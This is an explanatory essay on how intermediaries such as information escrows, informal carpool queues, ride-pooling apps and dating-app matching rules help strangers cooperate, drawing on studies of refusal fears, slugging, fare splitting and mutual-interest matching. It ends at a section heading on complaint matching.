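# AI intermediaries and cooperation between strangers

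## Why strangers avoid dealing directly, and what a go-between can change

An intermediary is a person, rule or program that people deal through instead of dealing with each other directly. Familiar examples are estate agents, court mediators, dating apps and payment services. More recent examples are AI systems that negotiate or mediate in ordinary language.

Two neighbours who could share a commute show why people would want a go-between. Both drive alone to the same business park each morning. If they took turns driving, each would save about half the fuel, but they never arrange it. One suspects that the other would say no, and that they would then have to keep meeting on the stairs. The other does not want to discuss petrol money and does not know whether the first is a safe driver. They miss out on the joint gains of the deal, meaning its total benefit to all parties, even though neither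 of them turned it down.

### Why people hold back

People fear refusal partly because they underestimate how likely others are to agree. *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008) found that people who asked for help underestimated their chances of a yes by as much as 50%. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) reviewed studies whose participants had made requests of more than 14,000 strangers, and found an average underestimate of 48%. In an experiment that Chicago Booth describes, Zhao and Epley had 50 park visitors ask strangers to take their picture. The first stranger agreed in 47 cases and the second in the other three, a better reception than the visitors had expected.

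Bohns argues that askers overlook how awkward it is to say no. If that is right, some of the strangers who agreed would rather have refused. *Ask in Person* reports the opposite error over email, where people overestimated how many strangers would comply with their requests. Communicating through a screen makes it easier to ask and, very probably, easier to decline. An intermediary that spares both sides the embarrassment may therefore lose a few reluctant agreements that a request in person would have secured.

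Someone who is fairly hopeful of a yes may still not want to go first. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) describe a first-mover disadvantage, the burden on whoever asks, offers or complains first. Their main example is sexual harassment, where the first person to accuse a harasser faces attacks on her credibility by herself, while later accusers have company. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe that each wait for another to jump in and find out whether there is a killer whale in the water.

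Making an offer also reveals information. In a lawsuit, a reasonable settlement offer can suggest a weak case, so *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1995) proposed keeping unmatched offers secret. Inventors face a harsher version of this problem. An investor will not pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but an investor who knows it can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which many relationships never formed because the entrepreneur feared imitation.

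Some people also avoid dealing directly simply because they dislike haggling. *Beyond Propensity* (Hunsaker, Zhang and Lee, 2025) reports five studies covering a total of 5,881 Americans. In one of them, 49.7% of adults said they would pay to avoid a negotiation. According to Nautilus, people said they would pay around $1,000 on average to avoid negotiating over a $20,000 car. These purchases were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to spend real money.

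Distrust remains even when both sides want the deal and have agreed on the terms. *Escrows are optics* (2021) describes this problem in a sale at a distance. The seller can vanish with the money if the buyer pays first, and the buyer can keep the goods without paying if the seller ships first. The neighbours have a milder form of the problem, because each has to trust the other to turn up when it is their turn to drive.

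### Four things an intermediary can change

An intermediary can keep an offer secret unless the other person makes one too, so that person never has to turn it down (hidden refusal). It can replace asking and haggling with a rule known in advance, such as a set price per mile (fixed procedure). It can verify, rate, insure or enforce, so that a passenger need not trust the driver personally (assurance). Even without doing any of these, it can show each neighbour forty more people who drive the same route (easier search).

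Easier search differs from the other changes because it does not affect whom people are willing to deal with. A woman who will share a car only with a colleague can use a good search tool to find one, but she still will not ride with a stranger. Hidden refusal, a fixed procedure and assurance can each change her mind about the stranger, but they remove different obstacles, so one cannot stand in for another. A way to express interest secretly can help someone who cannot bear to ask, but someone who fears a dangerous driver needs assurance, such as a background check.

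The number of deals is a poor guide to which effect is at work. If shared trips double after the launch of a carpooling app, the app may have made people bolder or found them more colleagues to ride with. *Confrontation Costs in Negotiations* (Gago, 2020) raises the same difficulty about online second-hand markets such as Facebook Marketplace. Economists have usually credited their growth to lower search costs. But buyers and sellers there also haggle by message, which spares them some embarrassment and would also bring growth.

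Gago tried to isolate the embarrassment in a laboratory experiment in Madrid with 406 participants. In each round, one member of a pair decided whether the two would bargain for three minutes over a sum such as €20. If they skipped the talks or failed to agree, each received a fallback amount, such as €12 for one and €5 for the other, so bargaining could not lose them money. It took no extra time either, because pairs who skipped the talks had to wait out the three minutes. The experimenter chose the partners and enforced every agreement, so participants did not have to find a partner or trust one to keep a deal.

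In the main version of the experiment, the deciders still skipped 30% of negotiations when these were face to face and 19% when they were by electronic chat. The share of possible deals that were made was nevertheless almost the same, at 66% face to face and 68% by chat, because pairs who did negotiate agreed more often in person (95%) than by chat (85%). Counting only deals would therefore miss the difference in how often people avoided negotiating.

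In another version, Gago gave the decider the final say on how to split the money, so nobody had to be persuaded. Deciders still skipped about a fifth of the negotiations, which is good evidence that the encounter itself puts people off. The evidence for a difference between the two channels is weaker. The gap shrank to 22% against 17%, and it was statistically significant only in the rounds with little money to gain, and only weakly there.

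A change to a deal can also affect only one side. *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants asked strangers to deface a library book, some offering a dollar or a candy bar in return. Offering payment made the askers more comfortable and their predictions more accurate, but the strangers were just as likely to agree without it.

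### The information escrow

In a financial escrow, a third party holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In an information escrow, the third party holds a message instead and releases it only if a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a matching message from the other side. Ayres and Unkovic stress that the escrow agent's job is mostly clerical. People have to trust the agent to keep a secret and follow instructions, but the agent usually has little discretion over when to release anything. College crush lists and systems that hold sealed settlement offers work this way.

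Ayres and Unkovic argue that an escrow can increase communication, even though it delays every message and never delivers some of them. When going first is risky, many people say nothing. Some of them will tell an escrow what they would never have told the other person, and if enough do, more information eventually gets through.

The neighbours can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that sharing the commute is worth 10 to the one who is thinking of asking, that a refusal would cost her 6 in embarrassment, and that she puts the chance of the other being willing at 30%. Asking directly is then worth

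0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2

and she keeps quiet. If she deposits her interest in an escrow instead, a match still brings her 10 and the lack of a match costs her nothing, so the deposit is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. For direct asking to pay, the chance *p* of a willing neighbour has to satisfy 10*p* > 6(1 − *p*), which means a chance above 6/16, or 37.5%. The deposit pays at any chance above zero.

The value of 3 is a best case because it assumes that every willing neighbour will make a deposit. If only half of them know about the escrow or bother with it, the value falls to 1.5. It also assumes that hearing nothing back does not hurt, although she may take a few weeks of silence as a refusal.

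If she underestimates her chances as badly as Bohns's askers did, her belief of 30% would go with a real chance of about 60%. Asking directly would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, so she would gain by knocking on the door. The escrow still helps her, because it doesn't depend on her beliefs being right.

Ayres and Unkovic warn that some deposits, which they call orphaned, will stay locked away forever because the condition for release is never met. To see how much this matters, they simulated a university in which each harassing professor has between one and four victims. They assumed that without an escrow, 10% of victims would complain directly, and some of the silent ones would follow once somebody else had complained. They then added an escrow that releases complaints once it holds two against the same professor. They assumed that 15% of the silent victims would use it, as would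 5% of those who would otherwise have complained openly.

With these numbers, the escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor faces an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, even though nearly 75% of the deposits stayed in escrow. For a professor with only one victim, the chance fell from 10% to 9.5%, because a single deposit has nothing to match. When Ayres and Unkovic raised the share of direct complainants from 10% to 70%, the escrow slightly lowered the overall chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%.

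The simulation's assumed percentages came from an informal poll of professors and students, so it can show only what is possible, but its logic applies generally. An escrow draws in people who would have said nothing, but it also diverts people who would have spoken up, so it helps most where silence is common. Where most people would ask anyway, some will instead make a deposit and wait for a neighbour who has never heard of the app.

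### When mutual interest is not enough

An escrow of this kind suits situations in which each person would go ahead if the other did. Ayres and Unkovic compare their complainants to players in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other joins in, so they can cooperate once they know that they are both willing.

Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two strangers agree to swap goods by post and will never deal with each other again. Each can cooperate by sending their goods or cheat by keeping them. The first number in each cell is trader A's payoff, and the second is trader B's.

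| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by cooperating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both cheat and end up with 1, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A situation is a social dilemma if each party does better by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

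Hidden refusal does not help here. Even if an escrow told each trader that the other was keen to swap, each would still gain more by cheating. Assurance does help, because it changes the payoffs. If an intermediary takes a security deposit from both traders and keeps 1.5 of it from anyone who fails to send the goods, cheating a cooperative partner yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cheating a partner who also cheats yields −0.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 1. A mediator in the game theorist's sense goes further and chooses the moves of everyone who delegates to it.

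The payment escrow in *Escrows are optics* reaches a similar result without a fine. The buyer locks the money in a vault that can pay only the seller, and only when the buyer releases it. A buyer who has received the goods gains nothing by withholding the money, since it can never come back, though a buyer could still withhold it out of spite.

Even with assurance, traders need to trust someone. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) says that escrows "outsource the trust" to a third party, which becomes a single point of failure. Traders then have to worry about whoever holds the money instead of about each other.

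Ratings provide some assurance, but a trader can threaten to answer a bad review with another. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) describes an information escrow designed to reduce this problem. The system publishes ratings only for transactions in which both parties have submitted one, so neither can see the other's rating before submitting their own.

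### Whose side the intermediary is on

A shared intermediary is a go-between that serves all the parties to a deal, as a court mediator does. A personal agent is an AI system that acts for only one party, its principal, as a lawyer does. A personal agent that bargains well may simply move money from the other side to its principal, without increasing the total gain. A shared intermediary can use what both sides tell it to find a deal that neither could see, but both then have to confide in it.

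Some designs combine partisan agents with a neutral environment. Stephenson and colleagues propose that an inventor and an investor each send a personal agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps the data inside it secret. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the system releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a later study of language models in this arrangement, the prompt explicitly instructs the seller's agent to represent the inventor's interests and to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak.

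In their model, suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 50 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 50, and the investor gets nothing. Inside the secure environment, the agents can realise the full 100. They split the extra 50 equally, which leaves the inventor with 75 and the investor with 25. This result is theoretical, and it holds only for ideas below a certain value, above which the providers of the secure hardware would profit by colluding to steal them. Several of the authors also work for blockchain companies, which would benefit from demand for such hardware.

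That split shows why "neutral" is ambiguous when applied to an intermediary. It can refer to the rules, the results, or the intermediary's own interests. The bargaining rule treats inventor and investor alike, yet the inventor gets three times as much because the inventor had something to fall back on. Whether that result is even-handed depends on whether each share is measured from zero or from what that party would have had without a deal.

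A go-between that treats both parties alike can also have its own interest in the outcome. Coben, a law professor and practising mediator, describes how a mediator may exaggerate progress to encourage a party to keep negotiating. Such a mediator is neutral between the parties but favours a settlement, which is a problem for anyone who would be better off without one. A platform that earns a fee on each completed deal has the same bias.

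In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a mediator with the openly stated aim of peace. Two subjects had to divide a resource, and each knew only whether he or she was strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the resource shrank, and a strong player facing a weak one took all that was left. Some pairs sent messages about their strength to each other. Others sent them in confidence to a computer program that both players knew about in advance. The program was designed to make peace as likely as possible, and it could recommend a division or refuse to mediate.

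In theory the program should have done better than direct talk, because a player can safely admit weakness to it, and it can recommend an equal split without revealing to a strong player that the opponent is weak. The subjects were more honest with it, especially about being weak, but they reached peace no more often than the pairs who talked directly. One reason was that the best version of the scheme depends on complete honesty. If even a few weak players pose as strong, a strong player who receives an equal split has more reason to suspect a weak opponent, and to fight.

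## Sharing a car with strangers: informal carpool lines and pooling apps

Near Washington, DC, commuters share cars with strangers every morning. They queue in a car park, a driver pulls up and names a destination, and the first two people in the queue get in. They don't need an app or any prior arrangement. This is called slugging around Washington and casual carpooling in the San Francisco Bay Area.

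Informal carpool lines date from the 1970s, when the Washington area opened motorway lanes reserved for cars with at least four occupants, later three. A driver short of passengers could now qualify for the lanes by giving a ride to a bus passenger going the same way. Pacific Standard's *Slugging* cites an estimate that about 10,000 people a day share rides this way around Washington. Studies in the 1990s put the Bay Area figure at about 8,000, and Houston has a smaller system.

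### Queuing instead of asking

Sluglines' *Slugging etiquette is just common sense* sets out for newcomers the code of conduct that regular sluggers follow. Riders take the next car in turn. The driver must take them all the way to the agreed destination, and nobody pays. Nobody has to talk, and those who do avoid religion, sex and politics. The driver controls the radio and the heating. Drivers may not pick up people standing outside the queue, an offence known as body snatching. In the Bay Area, riders keep quiet unless the driver speaks first, and they bring a dollar towards the bridge toll, though according to Berkeleyside (2022) many drivers never asked for it.

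These customs do much of what an intermediary would do, mostly by supplying a fixed procedure. Riders ask for a lift by standing in the queue, which puts no pressure on any particular driver. The price is fixed at nothing or a dollar, so there is no need to haggle. A rider can wave a car on and a driver can pass over a rider in full view of the others, whereas an escrow would hide these refusals. But the customs allow both for any reason, and the next car is usually minutes away.

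Jessica Walitt, a Bay Area driver who tried to revive informal carpooling after the pandemic, had been happy to pick up strangers at a carpool stop. When people online suggested that she offer lifts at bus stops, she was uncomfortable with the idea and doubted that it would be reliable. The trip would have been the same, with more or less the same passengers. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that the queue at the carpool stop made an odd offer feel ordinary.

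Strangers also have to trust each other's driving and intentions. The Federal Highway Administration's *Casual Carpooling Focus Group Study* (2013) gathered 83 people, most of them regular users, in eight discussion groups in Washington, Houston and the Bay Area. Safety was among newcomers' main worries, and some women had been nervous about being the only woman in a car with men. Many participants had ridden with a friend or colleague for the first few weeks, or had driven until they knew the routine.

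The lane rule provides some assurance because it puts three people in the car, so there is a witness. Custom also forbids drivers to leave a woman alone in the queue. Passengers in Washington turn down drivers who have given them an unpleasant ride. This amounts to a small reputation system, which depends on the same people returning to the same queue.

### What the lane and the toll contribute

Shaheen, Chan and Gaynor (2016), in *Casual Carpooling in the San Francisco Bay Area*, counted more than 20,000 passenger trips from four pickup points over 13 days in late 2013. At each point, the median rider waited less than two and a half minutes, and the median driver waited two minutes or less. In January 2014 they surveyed 503 riders at ten pickup points. 33% said they carpooled mainly because it was cheaper than the train or bus, 20% because it was convenient, 15% because it was faster, and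 1% for a social reason.

People may not know their own motives, so what they do when the savings disappear is better evidence. In the morning, a driver crossing the Bay Bridge with two passengers gets a faster lane and a cheaper toll. Drivers going home pay no toll, and most get no faster lane, so they have little reason to pick anyone up. Of the surveyed riders, 6% went home by carpool and 86% took the train or bus. A 1998 count found about 3,000 carpools in the morning and 187 in the evening.

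The commuters were no more afraid of strangers in the evening than in the morning. The evening trip also differs because riders who all got out downtown in the morning now need to reach many different suburbs. But drivers going as far as Vallejo do save time and toll money on the way home, and the only Bay Area focus-group members who reported carpooling both ways were in the Vallejo group.

Two other changes also suggest that saving time matters to carpoolers. Carpools crossed the bridge free until 2010, when they began paying $2.50. Daily participation then fell by 9%, from about 6,700 to 6,100. The fall was probably modest because carpooling still saved time. In Houston, a wider motorway with new toll lanes eased congestion, and many former passengers went back to driving.

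The riders' comfort with strangers is also less remarkable because most were already used to traveling with them. Three-quarters of those whom Shaheen and colleagues surveyed had previously taken the train or bus, where they shared a carriage or bus with many more strangers than the two in a carpool. Only 13% had driven alone. Drivers are better evidence of comfort with strangers, because they give up their privacy. They do so in the morning, when it saves them time, but more than 70% of drivers in the 1998 survey drove home alone.

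Riders and drivers gain from the arrangement, but others may lose. Bus and train operators lose fares in the morning and still have to carry the same people home. The 1998 survey also suggested that casual carpooling put 500 to 650 extra cars on the road, because some of the drivers would otherwise have taken public transport. An earlier study had left the effect on traffic unclear.

### When the queues emptied

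The Bay Area queues disappeared in March 2020 with the first pandemic restrictions. By late 2022 traffic had long since returned to the bridge, but the pickup points were still deserted. Former users remembered the etiquette and the faster lane was still there, but the system needs a steady supply of both riders and drivers, because a long wait at the kerb uses up the time the lane would save. "It sort of has to happen all at once," Walitt told Berkeleyside. She filled her car once, but on a later attempt only one rider turned up. They waited for another and gave up, and her commute that day took more than two hours.

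No company or agency had run the system, so nobody was responsible for restarting it. In August 2025 a commuter named Camille Bermudez took on the job by choosing one site in Oakland and publicising a start date. KQED's *Casual carpooling has officially returned to the Bay Area* reported about half a dozen carpools on the first morning. Journalists rode in three of them and Bermudez drove another. Two drivers who arrived early found no riders and left alone. UCSF, a university in San Francisco, has since told commuters that casual carpooling is back, still with no app or sign-up.

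Residents' groups and public agencies in Virginia planned a more expensive start. FFXnow's *New I-66 slugging network launching this fall to help commuters bypass tolls* (2026) reported in July that they intended to open new slug lines along a toll road in September. Federal money would pay for incentives, including prizes of up to $1,000 for commuters who logged their trips. Such prizes give people a reason to turn up before the lines are worth joining. The organisers also chose places near other public transport, so that riders nobody picks up can still get to work.

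### How an app pools two rides

Software can find a third person for the car without anyone having to queue. In ride-pooling, a company plans the trips centrally and sends a paid driver, whereas a driver who picks up sluggers is already going their way. *The Customer is Always Right* (Karaenke, Schiffer and Waldherr, 2021) describes how services such as Uber Pool and Lyft Line match their customers.

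Suppose Ana requests a shared ride, entering her pickup point and destination. The software sends a car, and while it is on its way, Ben requests a shared ride along part of the same route. The software can now reschedule the car to pick up Ana, then Ben, and drop off Ben, then Ana. It works out the shortest route between the four points and checks that neither passenger's delay would exceed a limit set by the company. Each passenger has already seen a discounted fare and pays it whether or not the software finds a match.

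Ana never has to ask Ben for anything, so he never has to turn her down. They don't discuss who gets out first or who pays what. The company sets the fares, and this kind of common pricing has also led to an antitrust case against Uber. If nobody suitable comes along, Ana benefits by riding alone at the discounted price, whereas in a carpool line she would have wasted time waiting.

In return, Ana gives up the slugger's right to look at a car and wait for the next one. She has agreed in advance to accept anyone the software chooses, as long as the delay stays within the limit.

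### Who gets passed over

The freedom to refuse a ride for any reason protects people who feel unsafe, but it also lets people act on prejudice. Sluggers at one Houston car park were used to companions in business clothes and felt less safe when someone was dressed differently. The Federal Highway Administration notes that people who look out of place at a pickup point may be passed over. In the Oakland area, by contrast, clothes made no difference. Nobody records refusals in a queue, so there is no evidence when a driver avoids riders of one race.

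The make-up of the queues can't show whether drivers pass over riders because of their race. Among the Bay Area riders who stated their race, 65% were white, compared with 42% of the region's residents. Hispanic or Latino riders made up 7%, compared with 24% of residents, and Black riders 9%, compared with 6%. Almost half of those who gave their income had household incomes above $100,000. Drivers' choices might explain some of these differences, as might the location of the pickup points or the kinds of jobs in central San Francisco. A proper test would send people who differ only in race to the same queues and record how often drivers pass them over.

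The matching procedure that Karaenke and colleagues describe leaves less room for this kind of choice because it uses places, times and willingness to share, not a rider's name or appearance. Ana cannot reject Ben for his looks before the car arrives, because she has not seen him. She could if an app showed her his photograph and let her decline.

But hiding profiles would also keep a woman from checking whether she would be the only woman in the car. The same profiles that would tell her this would let someone else avoid passengers of a particular race. Ratings are a possible compromise because they are supposed to describe how people behave, although a prejudiced passenger can rate others unfairly. Some focus-group members thought that ratings and driver certification would make them feel safer, especially in cars with only two occupants.

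It is unclear how much ratings would reassure a newcomer. When Shaheen and colleagues asked riders how best to introduce someone they knew to casual carpooling, 47% said they would go along with the person, 19% favoured a safety campaign and only 15% chose an online community. But these riders had all got over any fears without ratings, so their answers may underestimate how much ratings would reassure people who have stayed away.

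### Splitting the fare

Suppose Ana would pay 20 to ride alone, Ben would pay 14, and one car can carry both for 24. Sharing saves 10. If they split that saving equally, Ana pays 15 and Ben pays 9. If they split the cost in proportion to their solo fares, Ana pays 24 × 20/34, or about 14.1, and Ben pays about 9.9.

Ana does better under the proportional rule and Ben under the equal one, though both rules sound neutral. An equal split saves each of them 5, which is 25% of Ana's fare and 36% of Ben's. The proportional rule gives both a discount of about 29%.

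A platform that offers a flat 20% discount charges Ana 16 and Ben 11.2, a total of 27.2. The table assumes that a solo fare equals the cost of a solo trip.

| Pricing rule | Ana pays | Ben pays | Platform's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the saving | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Cost split in proportion to solo fares | 14.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Flat 20% discount, matched | 16 | 11.2 | +3.2 |
| Flat 20% discount, not matched | 16 | 11.2 | −6.8 |

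Without a match, the platform loses 4 on Ana and 2.8 on Ben. If *p* is the chance that it can pair them, it breaks even when 3.2*p* = 6.8(1 − *p*), so it needs a match 68% of the time. Karaenke and colleagues argue that this risk leads companies to extend the permitted delay as far as they can, since a longer delay makes more matches possible. The platform then reduces its risk by making Ana's trip longer.

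Karaenke and colleagues measure a rider's total cost as the fare plus the value of the time spent waiting and travelling:

cost = fare + (value of a minute × minutes from request to arrival)

Suppose picking up and dropping off Ben adds 12 minutes to Ana's trip, and she values each minute at 0.50. She loses time worth 6, which is more than she saves under any of the rules in the table, so she would have been better off alone. If Ben loses no time, the shared trip is still worthwhile overall, because it saves 10 in money and the lost time is worth only 6. If each paid 12, both would gain 2 after allowing for Ana's delay.

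Karaenke and colleagues propose something close to this. The app would ask riders how much they value their time, perhaps through a menu of urgency levels, and use the answers to choose matches and set prices. Riders would get a discount only if the app found them a match. In the model, agreeing to share never leaves a rider worse off than riding alone, as it can under the flat discount. In simulations based on real trip data, the method cut the total distance driven by up to 32% compared with no pooling. A real service would also need enough people to sign up.

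### Strangers or delay?

The cost formula has no term for the company of a stranger. If *s* is the amount that Ana would pay to avoid it, she gains from sharing only when

discount > (value of a minute × extra minutes) + *s*

With a discount of 4, someone whose *s* is 5 will refuse to share even if it adds no time. Someone who doesn't mind strangers but values a minute at 0.50 will accept any delay under eight minutes. Better matching can win over the person in a hurry by shortening the delay, but the person who dislikes strangers needs reassurance or a bigger discount. A company can't tell these customers apart just by counting how many decline to share. It would need a survey or experiment that varies the delay separately from whether the customer rides with a stranger.

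Carpool lines come close to a test with hardly any delay, because waits are short and everyone is going to the same part of town. Thousands of people a day shared cars this way, and some slept during the ride. Their *s* must have been smaller than the value of a saved toll, a cheaper journey or less time in traffic. But people who cannot bear to share never joined the queue. In 16 interviews by Shaheen and colleagues, conducted during commutes, riders gave safety as the main reason their friends and family stayed away.

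Relative to the size of their business, apps have not drawn comparable numbers of people into pooled rides. Karaenke and colleagues estimate that ride-hailing in the United States provides more than two billion rides a year, so many people are willing to get into a stranger's car. Yet Creutzig, Schmaus and colleagues (2024), in *Shared pooled mobility*, reviewed research from nine fields and found "no sign of relevant take up" of pooled travel. They warned that it might not be viable without suitable incentives and regulation.

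Some of that gap may come from a dislike of strangers, since a paid driver whom the company can identify is easier to trust than an unknown fellow passenger. Karaenke and colleagues attribute the gap to a vicious circle instead. When few people agree to share, the software finds poor matches with long detours, and the customers who get them stop agreeing to share. The Bay Area queues failed to recover for much the same reason, even though their users liked sharing.

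Price, speed and the number of other users seem to explain most of the differences in take-up. The best evidence is the contrast between mornings and evenings on the Bay Bridge, where the customs stayed the same but the savings changed. Social acceptability is more of a precondition. Without the queue and its etiquette, few drivers would have approached strangers at a bus stop, however good the carpool lane was. Once sharing is acceptable, making it more acceptable probably adds few riders unless the change also saves them money or time.

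An app can weaken customs that already work. The Washington focus groups considered a planned app that would match drivers with riders and charge the riders by distance. Most people said at first that they would not use it because they already had free rides. Some thought payment would spoil the camaraderie, and drivers expected paying passengers to want a say over the radio and the air conditioning. Others liked the idea that the app would make riding with a stranger safer. The most interested people were from Fort Belvoir, an army base that had no slug line. A few people said they might use the app only once, to find partners for a regular carpool.

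## Showing interest only when it is mutual: crush lists, dating apps and complaint matching

Classmates and colleagues will see each other again after a rejection, while a driver and a rider who turn each other down in a carpool line may never meet again. An information escrow for classmates and colleagues can use a mutual-interest rule, which reveals interest only when it is returned. American students were using this rule to find dates years before Tinder existed.

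### Crush lists

CrushFinder, a free service at more than two dozen American colleges, reveals a crush only when it is mutual. A user, Priya, enters the email addresses of up to five people she likes. The site invites each of them to enter their own crushes, without naming her. If Tom, one of them, enters her address too, the site tells them both. If he doesn't, he never learns that she named him, and she hears nothing, so she can't tell whether he isn't interested or ignored the invitation.

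The secrecy is imperfect, since Tom learns from the invitation that somebody likes him, and he may guess who. Even so, Ayres and Unkovic report that 30% of Princeton's student body signed up within 24 hours of the site's launch there in 2007.

At Yale in 2004, 773 people entered 5,143 crushes into a similar system before graduation, and it matched 856 couples. Each couple accounts for two crushes, so about one crush in three was mutual. The average participant named almost seven people and matched with 2.2 of them. Because there were more couples than participants, Ayres and Unkovic infer that at least some participants were not looking for one special person.

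Adding a name took seconds and had no consequences if the other person didn't reciprocate, so a student could list friends and people she was mildly interested in alongside a real crush. She could also name everyone she knew to find out who had named her. The only drawback was that those who had would then think she liked them. A limit of five names, like CrushFinder's, makes this harder and makes each name a stronger sign of interest. The Yale figures count only matches, so they don't show how many couples went on a date, or would have done so without the list.

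Ayres and Unkovic think the rule is most useful where an open approach could do harm. An unwanted advance to a colleague may itself be harassment, but an advance that stays in escrow never reaches the colleague.

### From classmates to strangers

Apps such as Tinder apply the same rule to people who have never met. A user says yes or no to each profile, and the app opens a chat only when two people have said yes to each other. The University of Maryland's business school explains that someone who does not "like" an admirer back never finds out about the interest (Maryland Smith, 2022).

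Hiding a refusal matters less between strangers, who can avoid each other afterwards. For many women, the bigger benefit of the mutual-interest rule is probably fewer unwanted messages. Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues (2016), in *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, studied a large North American site where anyone could write to anyone. Women there received an average of 51 messages in one month, and men received three. Under the mutual-interest rule, a woman would hear only from men she had already chosen.

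The rule also depends on people knowing whom they like before they know who likes them. Some people become interested in someone only after learning that the person likes them, and they can't learn this from a system that keeps every unreturned "like" secret.

### Looking without being seen

On the site that Bapna and colleagues studied, users could show mild interest by viewing someone's profile. Each user had a page listing recent visitors to their profile, so a man could see that a woman had looked at his even if she didn't write. Paying subscribers could browse without appearing on these lists. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 100,000 new users a free month of hidden browsing. Of those who received it, 98% left it switched on.

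The analysis covered active heterosexual users who were not already subscribers. Two people counted as a match if they exchanged at least three messages. The table gives monthly averages per user.

| | Women, visible | Women, hidden | Men, visible | Men, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles viewed | 43.7 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 79.7 |
| Matches the other person started | 3.20 | 2.61 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Matches the user started | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
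| All matches | 4.09 | 3.51 | 2.42 | 2.27 |

Hidden browsing made people bolder. They viewed more profiles, and white women became slightly more likely to look at someone of another race. But women's matches fell by 14% and men's by 6%, though the drop for men was small enough to be due to chance.

The loss came only from matches that the other person started. Visible women received an average of 0.63 first messages a month from men whose profiles they had visited without sending a message. Hidden women received 0.25, from men who found them in other ways, and didn't make up for this by sending more messages. Men start most of their own matches, so losing the others mattered less to them.

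Women whose visits were hidden also answered a smaller share of the people who wrote to them, 16.0% against 17.8%. Bapna and colleagues interpret this as greater choosiness. It may also be because men could no longer see these women's visits, so fewer messages came from men the women had already looked at, whom they were probably more likely to answer. Either way, the remaining matches were no better by the researchers' measures, which relied partly on other users' ratings of attractiveness. The drop in matches was similar when they counted only conversations of at least twelve messages.

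A visible profile visit works well as a hint because the visitor can deny that it meant anything, and if the other person doesn't write, no one has been rejected. This experiment did not test the mutual-interest rule, since the site allowed open messaging throughout. But it suggests that an app can hide too much, because someone too shy to go first may do better with a deniable hint than with a secret "like" shown only to people who have already liked them.

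People also choose differently when they know the other person likes them. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a dating platform where finding out whether someone likes you normally comes at a cost. Users who got this information free matched with people less similar to themselves.

Platforms have their own interest in what they hide. The site in the first experiment sold hidden browsing as part of a monthly subscription, although the feature reduced the average woman's matches.

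### Who should make the first move

Most dating apps let either person start a conversation, but Bumble requires the woman to do it when a man and a woman match. Kanoria and Saban, in *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*, use a mathematical model to work out when such a restriction helps.

In the model, each possible partner has a personal value to you between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. You can learn this value only through effort, such as reading a profile closely, but you can also propose without learning it.

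Suppose Dan expects to get 0.4 if he keeps searching. A woman he hasn't read about is worth 0.5 on average, so proposing to her blind gains him 0.1 if she accepts. If he reads first, he proposes only to women worth more than 0.4. They make up 60% of the total and beat 0.4 by an average of 0.3, so reading gains him 0.18 for each profile if the women accept. With *a* as the chance of acceptance and *c* as the cost of reading, he should read first when

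0.18*a* − *c* > 0.1*a*, or *a* > *c*/0.08

If the effort of reading is set at 0.02, a man should read before proposing only when more than a quarter of women would accept him. Otherwise, he does better by proposing to everyone. When men outnumber women, each man's chance of acceptance is low, so men propose with little or no reading and women have to do the sorting.

Kanoria and Saban's remedy is to stop the more numerous side from proposing. If women propose, Dan knows saying yes will produce a match, so reading is worth his time. He can also turn a woman down, which leaves her free for another man. Women lose a little because men occasionally refuse them, but in the model men gain much more.

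The model includes effort and lost opportunities as drawbacks but leaves out embarrassment. On the site that Bapna and colleagues studied, women sent a quarter as many messages as men, which suggests that many dislike going first. A rule that makes them go first could therefore be worse for them than the model implies. Bumble reduces the potential embarrassment by applying its rule only after a mutual match, when a woman already knows that the man likes her.

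Some practical evidence comes from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. Until 2014, its freelancers bid for jobs that clients had posted. The company then had clients approach freelancers instead, and a study cited by Kanoria and Saban found that users spent less effort searching and made more matches. This was part of a wider redesign, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

Hiding information about quality can help too. A job platform might have more workers than employers but only a few star workers. If employers can see who the stars are, some hold out for one and ignore everyone else, and many of those employers hire nobody. Ordinary workers expect no reply, so they apply everywhere without reading the advertisements.

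If the platform hides workers' quality scores and has employers make the first approach, employers stop holding out for a top worker and consider more people. Ordinary workers then hear from more employers and can be choosier. Kanoria and Saban show that when reading takes almost no effort, ordinary workers can gain substantially without making anyone else worse off. Dating apps already calculate scores for their users and keep them secret, though a photograph reveals some of the same information.

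### Two complaints about the same person

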